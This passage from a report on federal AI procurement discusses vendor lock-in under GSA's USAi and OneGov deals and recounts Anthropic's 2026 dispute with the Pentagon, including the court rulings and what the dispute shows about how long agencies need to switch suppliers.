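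USAi also followed the pattern that worries critics of the $1 deals, since it was free for about a year before GSA began to charge. GSA has less reason than a company to exploit customers who can't easily leave, but those customers would still have to pay more if GSA raised the fee.

The Center for Procurement Advocacy proposed a private version of the same idea, in which agencies would buy from companies that each offer many models on one platform. Agencies could then change models without changing suppliers. Several of the group's members sell such platforms. An agency could also become as dependent on a platform as on a chatbot. The group says that agencies could move their data and models elsewhere, but agencies would benefit from testing that claim before they sign a contract.

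Buyers also need to distinguish USAi from (US)AI, a Maryland contractor that sells its own Intelligent Computing Platform. Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that the company's discounts run through September 30, 2028.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Agencies can also lose a supplier over a political dispute that does not involve them. In early 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept the department's terms by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

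The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its military work to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). GSA removed Anthropic from both USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. Agencies that used USAi so they could switch between models therefore lost Claude there too.

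The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed that they were phasing out Claude, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). On March 26, a federal court in California temporarily blocked Trump's order. GSA (2026) then withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's products in early April, about five weeks after removing them.

Civilian use of Claude appears to have recovered well. In October, Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organizations were using it. Weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, and use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. These are the company's own figures, and fast growth is easier from a small base. But Wilkinson also found that Anthropic's relationships with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid. Health and Human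 Services, one of the departments that had been phasing out Claude, had by then given Anthropic an award without competition. Anthropic did not say whether the Treasury and the State Department had returned.

The Pentagon's ban has lasted longer. The department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws (A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, 2026). On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A Pentagon official responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

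On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic was considering its next step, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). GSA announced its new agreement with Anthropic a month after the ruling, so the federal government now offers Claude to civilian agencies at a discount while its largest department excludes it.

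The Pentagon also had a reasonable concern about dependence, because a supplier's terms could prevent it from doing something the law allows. But banning Anthropic from civilian agencies did not address that concern. The Treasury, for example, was not using Claude to control weapons. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after labeling it a risk, and took this as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. It may also show that the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace.

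ChatGPT customers face the same kind of risk. A future dispute between OpenAI and a president could interrupt federal use of ChatGPT within days, despite the agreement's price terms through 2028. Cities could probably keep using it, since Trump's order applied only to federal agencies. But if GSA removed OpenAI's products from the Schedule, a city that ordered them through it would need another contract.

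The dispute also gives some idea of how long it takes to leave a supplier. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. The court's order interrupted the civilian agencies' phase-out after a month, so it is unclear how long they would have needed. An office that uses ChatGPT mainly for drafting could probably switch in a few weeks. One that uses it to process claims might need the full six months, and would be much safer with a second product already approved.
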